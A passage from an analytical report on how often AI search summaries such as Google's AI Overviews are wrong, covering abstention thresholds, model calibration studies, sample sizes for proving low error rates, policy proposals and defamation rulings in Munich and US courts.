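| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed fewer right answers than wrong ones for every model, so it would be worthwhile even if a wrong answer did no more harm than a right one did good. A search product with far fewer errors to catch would probably lose more right answers for each wrong one removed, and it would have to run the model three times for each query.

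The same comparison applies when chatbots decline fewer questions. When they stopped declining NewsGuard's prompts, the share of responses that corrected a falsehood rose by 14 percentage points, and the share that repeated one rose by 17. This is an improvement only if the harm of repeating a falsehood is less than about 0.8 times the benefit of correcting one.

### Whether models know when they are likely to be wrong

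The rule is useful only if the system can estimate p. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, notes that such a rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it can estimate its chance of being right accurately. A model whose estimates are accurate is called calibrated. For example, about 80% of the answers it rates as having an 80% chance of being right are right.

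Recent models differ greatly in how well their stated confidence predicts whether they are right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on 41 questions, three times each, using a folder of financial documents, and had them state their confidence. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, and 98.5% on average, but only 83% were right. Withholding answers with less than 90% confidence would therefore have stopped none of its 21 wrong answers.

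Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated. It gave 97 answers a confidence of at least 90%, and 95% of those were right. Withholding answers below the same threshold would have reduced its wrong answers from 13 to 5 and its right answers from 110 to 92. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a right answer does good, so the threshold would suit questions about opening hours but not about an actor's age. When the folder also contained irrelevant documents, as a set of search results usually does, the share of right answers in Fable 5's top confidence range fell to 89%.

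This test is small and covers a specialised subject, and the automatic grader sometimes marked correct answers wrong because of their wording. GPT-5.6-sol may therefore be less overconfident than it appears. Sánchez first found that the models stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of their wrong answers in the fuller folder, but a provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%.

A developer can correct a consistently overconfident model by treating a stated confidence of 98% as 83%. This corrects the average confidence, but if nearly every answer gets the same number, no threshold can separate correct answers from wrong ones. For a threshold to work, the model has to give lower estimates to answers that are more likely to be wrong.

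GPT-5-mini's refusals suggest that some models can decline the questions they are likely to get wrong. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, it declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions and was right on about 43% of those it attempted. When told to guess, it attempted almost all of them, and only about 9% of the extra answers were right, assuming its accuracy on the questions it had already been answering stayed the same.

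Most models still answer too often when errors are heavily penalized. Kalai and colleagues told their four main models that a wrong answer would lose them the equivalent of 3 or 9 points, which corresponds to confidence thresholds of 75% and 90%. The models declined more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the consistency check, all four had negative scores, worse than if they had declined every question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 27B, given no threshold in its instructions, declined only when its confidence was below about 39%. That threshold would be right if a wrong answer did only 0.63 times as much harm as a right answer did good, which is true of few searches.

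Newer models are not always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated probability of being right and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and a constant estimate of 50% would score 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 and GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard setting, but the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than models from the previous generation. This matters for search because companies have a strong reason to use small, cheap models to answer billions of queries.

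Training can make a model's confidence more reliable. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) trained four models to match their confidence to how often they were right with the evidence available, which reduced Brier scores by up to 60% on clinical diagnosis and on questions that require several facts. The models' confidence also changed depending on which pieces of evidence they had, which a search product needs when retrieval returns a poor set of pages. Models can still be extremely overconfident on difficult tasks. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave itself, on average, a 61.7% chance of solving each of 87 open mathematics problems and solved 10.3% of them.

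A search company can score each answer by combining the model's own estimate of how likely the answer is to be right with other signs, such as disagreement between the retrieved pages. It can then use graded answers from its logs to find out how often answers with a given score are right.

### What a product team can do with an uncertain answer

The simplest option is to withhold the summary. A search page still shows its links, and an assistant can reply with a short list of relevant pages. This is usually better than a bare refusal, especially for a question about a drug dose, where a link to the official leaflet gives the reader most of what a correct answer would.

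A team can also withhold part of an answer. A summary with 13 claims has 13 chances to be wrong, and some errors do more harm than others, so the rule works better when applied to each claim than to the whole summary. A summary about the Fennay ferry could leave out an uncertain fare and keep the well-supported rule about the open deck. But it must not leave out the winter ban on dogs in the same way, because the rest of the answer would be misleading without it.

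Stating the uncertainty gives readers more information than withholding the answer does. But in the experiments described earlier, general confidence labels had little effect, while highlighting a specific doubtful number worked well. Kalai and colleagues suggest that withholding an answer may be better when readers tend to ignore such warnings.

For any of these options, the team needs a threshold for each kind of question. It can group searches by what a wrong answer could lead to, then estimate c and measure errors separately for each group. Subject headings such as "health" are too broad for this. When babies start to crawl and how much paracetamol to give a baby are both health questions, but they need very different thresholds.

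Severe errors also need their own count. Suppose 1,000 summaries contain 30 trivial errors that each do b of harm, five that waste a trip (4b each), and one that gives a dangerous dose (99b). The error rate is 3.6% and the total harm is 149b, two thirds of it from the dangerous dose. Halving the trivial errors would cut the error rate by more than 40% but the total harm by only 10%.

### What Google says about health and finance

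Google has adopted some of these options without publishing any numbers. In its 2025 account of AI Overviews, Google says it has "an even higher bar" for showing information from reliable and trustworthy sources on "Your Money or Your Life" queries, its term for subjects where information quality is critically important. Overviews for many of these queries also include advice on when to consult an expert or verify the answer. Google also tries to limit overviews for searches where there is little good information online. In 2024, after the launch errors, Google said it aimed not to show overviews for hard news and had added restrictions for health.

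Summaries can still be common where the bar is higher. In the sample collected by Xu and colleagues, overviews appeared for 26.6% of health searches and 26.2% of business and finance searches, about twice the overall rate of 13.7%. The rates for politics (7.5%) and law and government (9.6%) were below average. Google could be applying a strict threshold to health and still showing many summaries if good medical pages make most answers reliable. It publishes neither its thresholds nor its error rates by subject, so outsiders can't check. The frequency of overviews in a category also poorly predicted how well the cited pages supported them.

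In finance, Google seems to treat live prices differently from explanations. Search Engine Journal reports that AI Overviews appear for only 7% of searches for individual stock tickers, and that most searches for live prices return ordinary results. This fits the rule, since a price that is a few minutes old may be wrong and Google already has a live feed to show instead.

Accuracy may not be the only factor in whether an overview appears. According to Stan Ventures, a search marketing firm, a Google executive said that overviews appear less often for searches where people ignore them. Engagement shows whether people find an overview useful, but readers who can't recognise a wrong answer may engage with it as much as with a right one.

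Google has also withdrawn summaries after complaints, including those on liver tests that the Guardian reported. EMARKETER's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries* describes another of the newspaper's examples, an overview that wrongly listed a Pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. Google's clinical team reviewed the examples and reportedly found the information "often accurate" (ContentGrip's *Google removes AI Overviews on medical queries*). Being accurate often is not nearly enough for a question on which a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

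### How many questions it takes to show a low rate

Showing that errors are rare takes a large test. If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n independent answers is (1 − e)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 answers without an error, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. To show a rate below 0.1%, the tester needs 3,000 answers without an error.

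Every error found raises the number of answers needed:

| Errors found | Answers needed to show a rate below 1% | Answers needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | about 475 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 1,050 | about 10,500 |

A good system can easily fail a test of the minimum size, 300 questions. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of answering all 300 without an error. For an 80% chance of showing that such a system's error rate is below 1%, the tester needs nearly 2,000 questions.

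The rule is also useful for judging a reported zero. Sánchez checked 25 answers that the automatic grader had passed and found no errors, but the error rate among passed answers could still be as high as about 13%. States United found no factual errors in 402 election responses, which gives a limit of about 0.7%, or 0.9% if the 79 responses that were mostly lists of links are excluded. The real limit is higher because many of the questions were similar, so the responses weren't independent.

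These numbers apply to each group of questions separately. A company that wanted to show an error rate below 0.1% in each of 20 groups would need at least 60,000 graded answers, so such a strict test makes sense only where errors do the most harm. If the grader catches only 80% of errors, each group needs 3,750 clean answers instead of 3,000. Passing the test shows only that the group's average error rate is low. To find out whether the threshold works, the tester has to sample answers whose estimated chance of being right is just above it.

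### Objections to putting a price on errors

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows the true values of b and c. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls a penalty based on real harm "impractical" because it would depend on the problem, the product and the users.

Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's guidance for its models only ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking is compatible with any threshold between 0% and 100%.

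A rough estimate of c/b, the harm from a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one, is often enough. If an answer has a 90% chance of being right, a team only has to decide whether an error would do more than nine times as much harm as a right answer would do good. The answer is clearly yes for a drug dose and no for an actor's age. For the harder cases in between, a company could at least publish the ratio it chose so that others could dispute it. A company that shows summaries without choosing a ratio has still accepted one, because any threshold for showing an answer implies a value of c/b.

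A harder problem is that the rule adds up gains and losses across different people. At a 99% threshold, the few minutes saved by each of 99 people exactly offset the harm to one person who takes the wrong dose, but they don't compensate that person. That person may not have chosen the risk either, because the summary appears whether or not the searcher wants it. Averaging also hides differences between readers. A pharmacist would probably notice a wrong dose, but a worried parent might not, so a threshold that suits the average of the two is too low for the parent.

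An error rate of 0.1% on a million searches about drug doses means 1,000 wrong answers. More searches also bring proportionally more benefit, so volume alone doesn't change the acceptable rate. The acceptable rate is lower when harm grows faster than the number of people misled. If 1,000 voters misread different web pages, they make different mistakes, but one wrong summary could send all of them to the polls on the wrong day and change the result of a close election. Getting a popular question right also costs less per person, because one expert check serves everyone who asks it.

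## The arguments over a stricter standard for search summaries

Neither Google nor its main critics have proposed a maximum error rate for factual answers. Google told The Deep View that AI Overviews meet "the same high-quality bar" as its other search features, but it has not published what that standard is. The critics think that text Google writes and places above the links should meet a higher standard.

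The only numerical standard in the debate is for responses to mental-health crises. In its assessment *Google Search* (2026), Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates technology for families, expects a product to respond to at least 95% of clear signs of a crisis with a hotline or a medical referral. On accounts set up for children, AI Overviews did so 58% of the time and AI Mode 77%. Common Sense Media chose 95% instead of 100% because trained crisis responders also miss some cases. It sets no threshold for factual answers and calls average accuracy "the wrong measure" for a default answer machine.

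### The case for a higher bar

People who search on Google may get an AI answer without asking for one, unlike people who open ChatGPT. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told The Deep View that putting AI text first implicitly tells people to trust it. eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026) found no documented setting that removes summaries from a child's account and keeps ordinary results. Nobody disputes these facts, and if they matter, they justify a stricter standard for AI Overviews than for assistants, even when both make the same errors.

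Xu and colleagues suspect that the default also most affects the people who know least about the subject they are searching. Overviews are far more common for queries worded as questions, and people who type a full question may be less familiar with the subject and more dependent on the answer. The study had no data on users, so it could not test this.

Bader's main worry is "not the accuracy rate, it is the scale". With 2.5 billion monthly users, even a low error rate produces a huge number of wrong answers, but the number of right answers grows in proportion. Scale is a better argument for careful measurement than for a stricter standard. Proving an error rate below 0.1% in each of 20 groups of questions would take 60,000 graded answers. At an assumed $10 each, they would cost Google $600,000, or about a fortieth of a cent per monthly user.

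Large totals can also mislead. Common Sense Media calculates that a system that detected 95% of crisis signals would still miss about 1,900 a year in the US. This assumes that each of the roughly 38,000 Google users expected to die by suicide each year makes one recognisable search beforehand. If only half of them did, the figure would be about 950.

A stronger argument is that a wrong summary sounds as confident as a right one. When Common Sense Media asked about events that hadn't happened, AI Overviews rejected the false premise only about half the time, compared with about 80% for AI Mode. Asked about a Supreme Court ruling on student data privacy "last Thursday", an overview described a unanimous decision and named a defendant, although there had been no such ruling. A bad web page often has an odd address or a shabby design that makes readers wary, but a summary removes those signs.

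Google could make the wording of uncertain answers more tentative, but the evidence on whether this would help is mixed. The Deep View describes an experiment from the research of Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, in which people saw a trivia question and only the opening words of a reply. Nearly 90% trusted the reply if those words expressed certainty, and about 90% chose to look up the answer themselves if the words expressed doubt. But Warren and colleagues found that confidence labels on complete answers made almost no difference. The results probably differ because Sap's participants had only the opening words to judge by. On a results page, people would also see a plausible answer, which could make them less likely to heed the warning.

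The standard reply to these concerns is that readers can check the answers. Google advises them to in fine print under its overviews, although Common Sense Media found that this notice doesn't always appear. Pratik Verma, chief executive of Okahu, a company that helps people use AI, told the New York Times that Google's summaries were about as accurate as any leading AI system, and advised, "Never trust one source". Olivier Toubia of Columbia Business School partly blames users. He told The Deep View that many of them know that one answer in ten is wrong but assume that theirs is among the other nine.

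The best-supported argument for a stricter standard is that readers can't be relied on to check overviews. In the Pew data, they clicked a source cited in the overview on 1% of visits, and Oumi found that more than half of correct overviews had links that didn't fully support them. "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" asked Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive, in an article carried by the Miami Herald.

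Critics also argue that Google's role has changed because it writes the statements in a summary itself, rather than just pointing to other people's. The News/Media Alliance, a trade group for US publishers, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice that Google was generating "new" content from publishers' pages and placing it at the top of the results. Google defends the summaries by saying that they rest on, and link to, reputable pages.

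Evidence can show who made a given error. The advice to eat rocks, for example, was on a web page before it was in an overview. But 2.7% of the claims that Xu and colleagues checked contradicted a page that the overview cited, and most of those errors were probably Google's own. Audits can't settle whether a company should meet a higher standard for sentences it writes than for pages it lists, because that is a moral and legal question.

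### The case against

Removing a summary helps readers only if the ordinary links are better, and comparisons between the two don't clearly favour the links. Xu and colleagues found that which is more credible depends on how far down the page people read. On their credibility scale from 0 to 1, the pages cited in overviews averaged 0.74, slightly below the first ordinary result at 0.78. Across the whole first page, the overviews' sources scored well above the ordinary results, at 0.73 compared with 0.62. About half of the ordinary links led to social media, video sites and forums, compared with 14% of the links in overviews.

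The overview's sources are therefore slightly worse than the top result, but better than what a reader would find by clicking around. In either case, the reader has to trust that the summary matches its sources, and it may not, even when the sources are good. The objection is a good reason not to treat links as error-free, but it doesn't show that summaries are accurate enough.

Google has also objected to the questions in the tests by Oumi, NPR and Common Sense Media. According to eWeek, Google complained that Common Sense Media used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" and said that many of the results could not be reproduced. Sap called the objection to Oumi's questions "somewhat valid". The objection applies to any claim about how often people see errors, but it is much weaker against a stress test, which is meant to show how a product handles rare and dangerous questions.

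Sap points out that harm from wrong health answers is hard to study without knowing what people type into Google. Google knows how often people ask unusual questions, and as long as it keeps that information to itself, the complaint about such questions is mostly a reason to give researchers access.

A stricter standard would also remove correct answers. According to Travel Tomorrow, Google says "the vast majority" of overviews are "factual and helpful". Under the threshold rule, losing correct answers is worthwhile only where errors do much more harm than correct answers do good, as with many questions about cancer drugs.

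Links can be dangerous too. When a Common Sense Media tester wrote that they felt like a burden to their family, AI Mode returned only a list of links, including forums where people discuss suicidal thoughts. The organisation accepts that withholding a summary can be right for sensitive searches, but it wants a fixed box of verified resources shown instead. The objection about lost answers therefore applies more to blanket bans than to selective ones.

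Companies might also game a fixed limit, for instance by showing more summaries on easy subjects. A company under pressure to meet a target for accuracy alone might accept worse sourcing. In Oumi's results, the error rate fell from 15% to 9% between October and February while the links' support for correct answers got worse. Such a target would have measured only the improvement.

A limit can also go out of date. Google could not have met a limit of 10% wrong answers on Oumi's questions in October, but it would have met it by February, and the limit would then have given it no further reason to improve. But regulators and companies can revise a limit. Common Sense Media calls 95% its "current" minimum and wants new tests every three months until Google fixes the failures. These problems justify using several measures and updating them often rather than having none.

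### What each side stands to gain

Google sells advertising on its results pages, and summaries don't displace it. Xu and colleagues found a Google ad on 2.2% of results pages with an overview. They sampled trending searches, and the share is probably much higher for shopping searches. At least half of the pages cited in overviews also carried ads, which earn money for publishers only if people visit.

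Publishers would lose revenue from search traffic even if every summary were correct. A more accurate summary gives readers less reason to click, so a stricter standard wouldn't solve this problem and could make it worse. The News/Media Alliance's chief executive, Danielle Coffey, has called links "the last redeeming quality of search" because they brought traffic and revenue. She wants publishers to be able to keep their work out of AI features without disappearing from Google. Google argued against this in the UK, calling publishers "free riders", but later said it would explore an opt-out. The Alliance was "cautiously optimistic".

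Public broadcasters have a similar interest in how AI companies use their work, though their stated concern is trust. *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (EBU, 2025) quotes the EBU's deputy director general, Jean Philip De Tender, warning that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all". The EBU and its members want regulators to enforce existing laws, and they want independent monitoring to continue. They are not asking for the products to be withdrawn, and the BBC's Peter Archer said, "We want these tools to succeed".

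The testers have interests too. Oumi used its own checking model, so publicity for the test also promotes the model. Okahu's business depends on people using AI. Common Sense Media's institute takes money from industry, including makers of some of the products it rates. Google financially supports NPR. Academic auditors are asking for data access that they would use in their own research.

### Five proposals compared

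| Proposal | Who proposed it | What it would require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy targets published by topic | Xu and colleagues | Agreed topics, random samples and a trusted grader | Results depend on which queries count |
| Independent audits with data access | Xu and colleagues, Full Fact, Bader, Common Sense Media | Query data or protected test accounts | Privacy, and auditors who depend on the company |
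| No summaries on some health topics | Xu and colleagues, in general terms | A reliable way to recognise those topics | Loses right answers |
| Clearer sourcing | Common Sense Media, Xu and colleagues | Redesigned links and labels | Few readers open the links |
| A choice to turn summaries off | Common Sense Media, school districts, some politicians | A setting for users, parents or schools | Protects only people who use it |

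Targets by topic would stop a company from offsetting poor medical answers with good ones about celebrities, but they are hard to define. In the Washington University data, the cited pages supported 76.9% of claims about jobs and education. Leaving out searches for live information, such as school closures, raises that figure to 87.7%. Google would therefore meet an 85% target only if those searches were excluded.

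Audits have the widest support. Xu and colleagues suggest a data connection built for auditors, or formal agreements to share data with researchers. Bader thinks companies that deploy AI at Google's scale are obliged to pay for independent audits, which leaves open who would choose the auditor. Common Sense Media wants protected accounts for safety researchers, because Google flagged and removed many of its test accounts.

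Full Fact also wants auditors to have access to AI companies' systems, and cites a remark by the head of Microsoft AI that there is now broad agreement on this. But that agreement is about safety, and a company could accept a safety audit without letting anyone measure its factual errors. *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* (Brooker, 2026) reports that Google itself has proposed an independent regulation body, though in a paper on US AI governance in general. An audit also produces only information, so someone would still have to decide what error rate is too high.

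Xu and colleagues ask Google to limit summaries more carefully where errors are likely or have serious consequences, but they don't name topics. Google's removals of health summaries have been much narrower. After the Guardian's reports on liver tests, it withdrew summaries for specific phrases, not for health searches as a whole (Android Authority, 2026). Google said it kept summaries about cancer and mental health because they linked to well-known and reputable sources (Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*). Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust welcomed the removals but warned that the underlying problem remained (IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*).

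Removing AI answers for one search phrase at a time depends on a journalist or patient noticing each error first, while removing them for a whole subject discards many useful answers. Sap suggests moving AI answers to a separate tab, which he thinks would be "slightly" better. This could be a reasonable compromise for health searches, because people who wanted an AI answer could still get one.

Xu and colleagues want to make sourcing clearer with links that are more prominent and easier to click. Common Sense Media instead wants Google to replace its footnote-style links with a design that implies less support for the answer, because a link often means only that the system consulted the page. It also wants institutional sources to look different from forum posts. Accurate labels would prevent some misplaced trust, but they wouldn't resolve Koukoumidis's complaint that readers can't check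 the answer, because they can do that only if the linked page contains the claim.

The proposal to let people turn summaries off led to a public conflict in November 2026. New York and Los Angeles, the two largest US school districts, had restricted students' use of AI in September. Google then said that schools could switch off its AI tools but would lose Search if they did, because "Search and AI are deeply integrated". By 16 November, Los Angeles had removed AI Overviews from school devices anyway, probably with another company's software, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026). Fairfax County in Virginia reportedly built plug-ins to do the same. These workarounds show that the summary can be removed from the page without losing the links, even if Google uses other AI to rank them.

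Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, accused Google of trying to "hold school districts hostage" (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*). Senator Ed Markey demanded that Google reverse the policy. NPR's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026) includes a possible explanation for the policy from Tracy Pizzo, a former Google employee. Google had just defeated antitrust suits from publishers after a judge accepted that Search and AI were a single product, and an off switch for AI would be evidence that they could be separated. Antitrust experts told NPR that they weren't entirely convinced but didn't rule it out.

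Tangermann (2026), in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*, argues that everyone, not just schools, should be able to turn the summaries off. A switch would answer the complaint that summaries are forced on people, but it wouldn't make the summaries people still see more accurate, and people who don't know that summaries can be wrong have no reason to look for the switch. Common Sense Media's proposal goes further for children by turning AI features off by default on accounts that Google knows belong to minors or schools.

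### Disputes about facts and about responsibility

Much of this disagreement is about facts that can be measured. Google could use its own logs to estimate how often overviews are wrong on ordinary searches. Measuring harm would take longer, because researchers would have to find out what people did after reading a wrong answer and what they would have done if they had been shown links instead.

Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. Suppose everyone accepted that 2% of summaries were wrong and that a reader could catch any error with one minute of checking. Verma could still advise readers to check, and Bader could still say that a small disclaimer doesn't absolve the company. If 1,000 readers all check, they spend 1,000 minutes to catch about 20 errors, or 50 minutes per error. If they all ask the same question, Google could check one answer and show it to everyone, which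 would take far less time. If they ask 1,000 different questions, Google would need as many checks as the readers and would save no time. If checking time were the only consideration, Google should take more responsibility for popular questions than for rare ones.

Common Sense Media objects that the burden of checking falls on children, who are still learning to judge sources. Full Fact wants machines that inform millions of people to meet "the same high standards we expect from people in public life". That principle puts the responsibility on the company but doesn't specify an acceptable error rate.

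Whoever is responsible, someone harmed by a summary first has to show what it said. When Common Sense Media repeated identical history questions, 43% of the repeats produced answers that differed materially in accuracy, depth or perspective. Readers also rarely save a copy. Common Sense Media says that changing answers and missing copies together make redress and regulatory review close to impossible. A dated record of each overview and its links would solve much of the problem, and Google is the only company that could keep one.

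## What courts and regulators require

None of the main laws that apply to AI answers in the EU, the UK or the US sets a maximum error rate. The EU's AI Act comes closest. For "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, Article 15 will require an "appropriate level of accuracy", and their makers will have to declare accuracy figures in the instructions. The Act doesn't define "appropriate" as a number, though, and general web search isn't on its list of high-risk uses.

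People have challenged AI answers under older laws, mostly defamation law. In these cases, the court looks at specific false statements about a person or company, and the product's average accuracy has little or no effect on the result.

### The Munich injunction

In January 2026, a Google search for the German publisher Verlagshaus24 and the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". Google's autocomplete had suggested the word. The overview stated that the publisher lured customers into subscriptions, billed them after phone calls that never took place, and often changed its name so that people couldn't identify it. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about a different business, which didn't mention the publisher.

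The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still brought up a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Other overviews later included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business.

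On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted the two companies most of the injunction they sought (case 26 O 869/26). Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats one of the banned statements about the companies. The order is interim and awards no damages.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. German courts treat an ordinary search engine as an indirect infringer, which has to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. But the Munich court held that the overview was Google's own statement, which made Google a direct infringer. The overview answered the question in its own words, under its own headings, and ended with advice on what to do. It also contained claims that were on none of the linked pages. These claims were central to the court's reasoning, and Xu and colleagues would have labelled them *Omitted* in their audit.

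The judges also had practical reasons for holding Google liable. Google can compare an overview with the pages it draws on without contacting their owners, and a search engine is still usable without summaries. If Google weren't liable, the publishers would have nobody to sue, because the websites had never made the claims.

Google also argued that users know not to trust AI text blindly and can check it through the links. The court accepted that this might be true but held that a speaker normally remains liable for a false statement even if people could disprove it by doing more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, because many people read only the headline. The overview was a complete answer with no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every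 link. Its reasoning is consistent with evidence that few users open the cited sources.

According to the official German text, LG München I (2026), this kind of liability doesn't depend on fault, a clause that the English translation leaves out. Google could therefore not have defended itself by showing that it had been careful or that its summaries are usually right. Google said publicly that "the overwhelming majority of responses provide accurate information", as quoted in Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), which may well be true but doesn't answer a claim about one false statement.

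Techdirt calls the ruling "a big problem for Google" because no AI system is always right, and suggests that the company might have to remove overviews in Germany. The judges said that a duty to check a statement might arise only after someone has pointed out that it could be unlawful, but they didn't have to decide this because the publishers had complained twice. If higher courts adopt that limit, Google will need an effective complaints process, which is much easier to build than a model that never makes a mistake.

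On 1 June, Berlin Regional Court II took a different view of AI summaries when it rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results, according to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an article by the law firm Grünecker. The court held that users understand such text as a summary of other websites, and it declined to treat the text as the search company's own commercial communication. The two decisions don't directly conflict because they concern different areas of law. The Berlin reasoning is also harder to apply to the Munich facts, since a statement that appears on none of the websites can't be a summary of them.

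Grünecker finds support for the Berlin view in an EU code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which doesn't treat everything a model writes as its provider's own statement. This support is weak because the code isn't binding and there is little reason for a transparency code to settle who is liable for a falsehood.

Vetrugno (2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*) considers the falsehood in the Munich case "ordinary enough" but the court's theory of liability unusual. A higher court may review that theory, because Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). A Google spokesperson said the case was about "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). No appeal decision is known as of early December 2026.

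### Four American lawsuits

No US plaintiff is known to have won damages at trial over a false AI answer. The main cases stand as follows:

| Case | Alleged false statement | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | A radio host had been accused of embezzlement | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | The state's attorney general was suing a solar company | Returned to state court, January 2026 |
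| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | An activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Google's motion to dismiss denied, July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google, Illinois | An author was serving a life sentence | Amended complaint, October 2026 |

In the Walters case, a radio host lost partly because the journalist who got the false information from ChatGPT didn't believe it, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. A reader's disbelief doesn't protect AI companies everywhere. In Delaware, for example, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that anyone believed the statement.

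Wolf River Electric may have the strongest case of the four. It says an AI Overview reported a lawsuit by Minnesota's attorney general that didn't exist and that none of the cited pages mentioned. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), the company can point to specific lost business, including a $150,000 contract that a customer cancelled in March 2025 because of what Google had displayed. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated total damages of $110 million to $210 million.

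So far, the court dispute has been about where to hear the case. Google asked to move it to federal court 87 days after receiving the complaint and a letter stating the $24.7 million, past the 30-day limit. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state court. That ruling doesn't decide whether Google defamed anyone.

On 24 July, Delaware judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). His complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools made between August and October 2025, including invented convictions and an invented ex-wife. Google doesn't claim they are true. Starbuck had already sued Meta over a chatbot and then dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

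Delaware's standard for surviving a motion to dismiss is low. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether a win is reasonably conceivable. Starbuck alleges that the false statements reached 2,843,917 users, a figure he got from Google's own AI. Adams accepted that the figure might be accurate. But a chatbot wouldn't normally have access to such records, so the number may well be another hallucination, and Starbuck will need better evidence to win.

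The fourth case also involves AI Overviews. James Keene, whose FBI work inspired the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that overviews described him as a prisoner serving a life sentence, apparently confusing him with an inmate he had befriended for the bureau. A federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October (Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*, 2026).

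### What the company has to have known

Unlike the Munich court, American courts require some degree of fault before they award damages for defamation. A private person or business usually has to show at least negligence, meaning that the defendant didn't take reasonable care. A public figure has to prove "actual malice" with clear and convincing evidence that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

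The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) points out that actual malice depends on what people at the company knew, not what the AI "knew". Adams adds that a plaintiff has to prove actual malice by the individuals responsible for the publication. No employee reads an AI answer before it appears, so a public figure will find this very hard to prove for the first false answer. It becomes easier if the answer keeps appearing after the company has received a complaint.

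Walters argued that OpenAI had acted with actual malice because it knew ChatGPT could hallucinate and marketed it as a research tool anyway. The Georgia court found that this general knowledge was not enough, because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. An average error rate can rarely supply that evidence. If 9% of a product's answers are wrong, any one answer is still probably right. A test showing that the product was wrong 60% of the time when asked about people's criminal records would be much more useful to a plaintiff.

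Starbuck's case is different because he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared. Adams hadn't seen the letters, but she held that they might have identified the same falsehoods and that the responsible staff might have read them and done nothing. If Starbuck can prove that, the general accuracy of Google's AI will hardly matter.

For a private company such as Wolf River, negligence is easier to prove, and error rates may be more relevant. A court could ask whether Google had tested its answers about lawsuits against businesses, what it found, and whether a reasonable company would have withheld such answers. Google's internal test results could therefore help either side.

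### Warnings in court

According to the legal news service Mealey's (2026), Google argued in a brief filed in the Keene case on 12 January 2026 that AI Overviews don't defame anyone, because their disclaimers would keep ordinary users from believing that they convey facts. This is an awkward position for a company that also tells the public that nearly all of its overviews are accurate.

OpenAI benefited from its warnings in the Walters case, but only after both sides had gathered evidence. An expert witness for OpenAI described the warnings that users saw, and Walters didn't rebut that testimony. The court considered the warnings together with the other circumstances, including Walters's lack of evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew the answer was false.

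Adams declined to decide how much weight to give Google's warnings, because she had no evidence of their wording, their prominence or which users saw them. She also noted that Google had cited no case on how a warning affects a claim that a company deliberately made false statements. In Munich, the judges found that the overview itself contained no indication that it might be unreliable, and they held that users' ability to check it didn't excuse Google.

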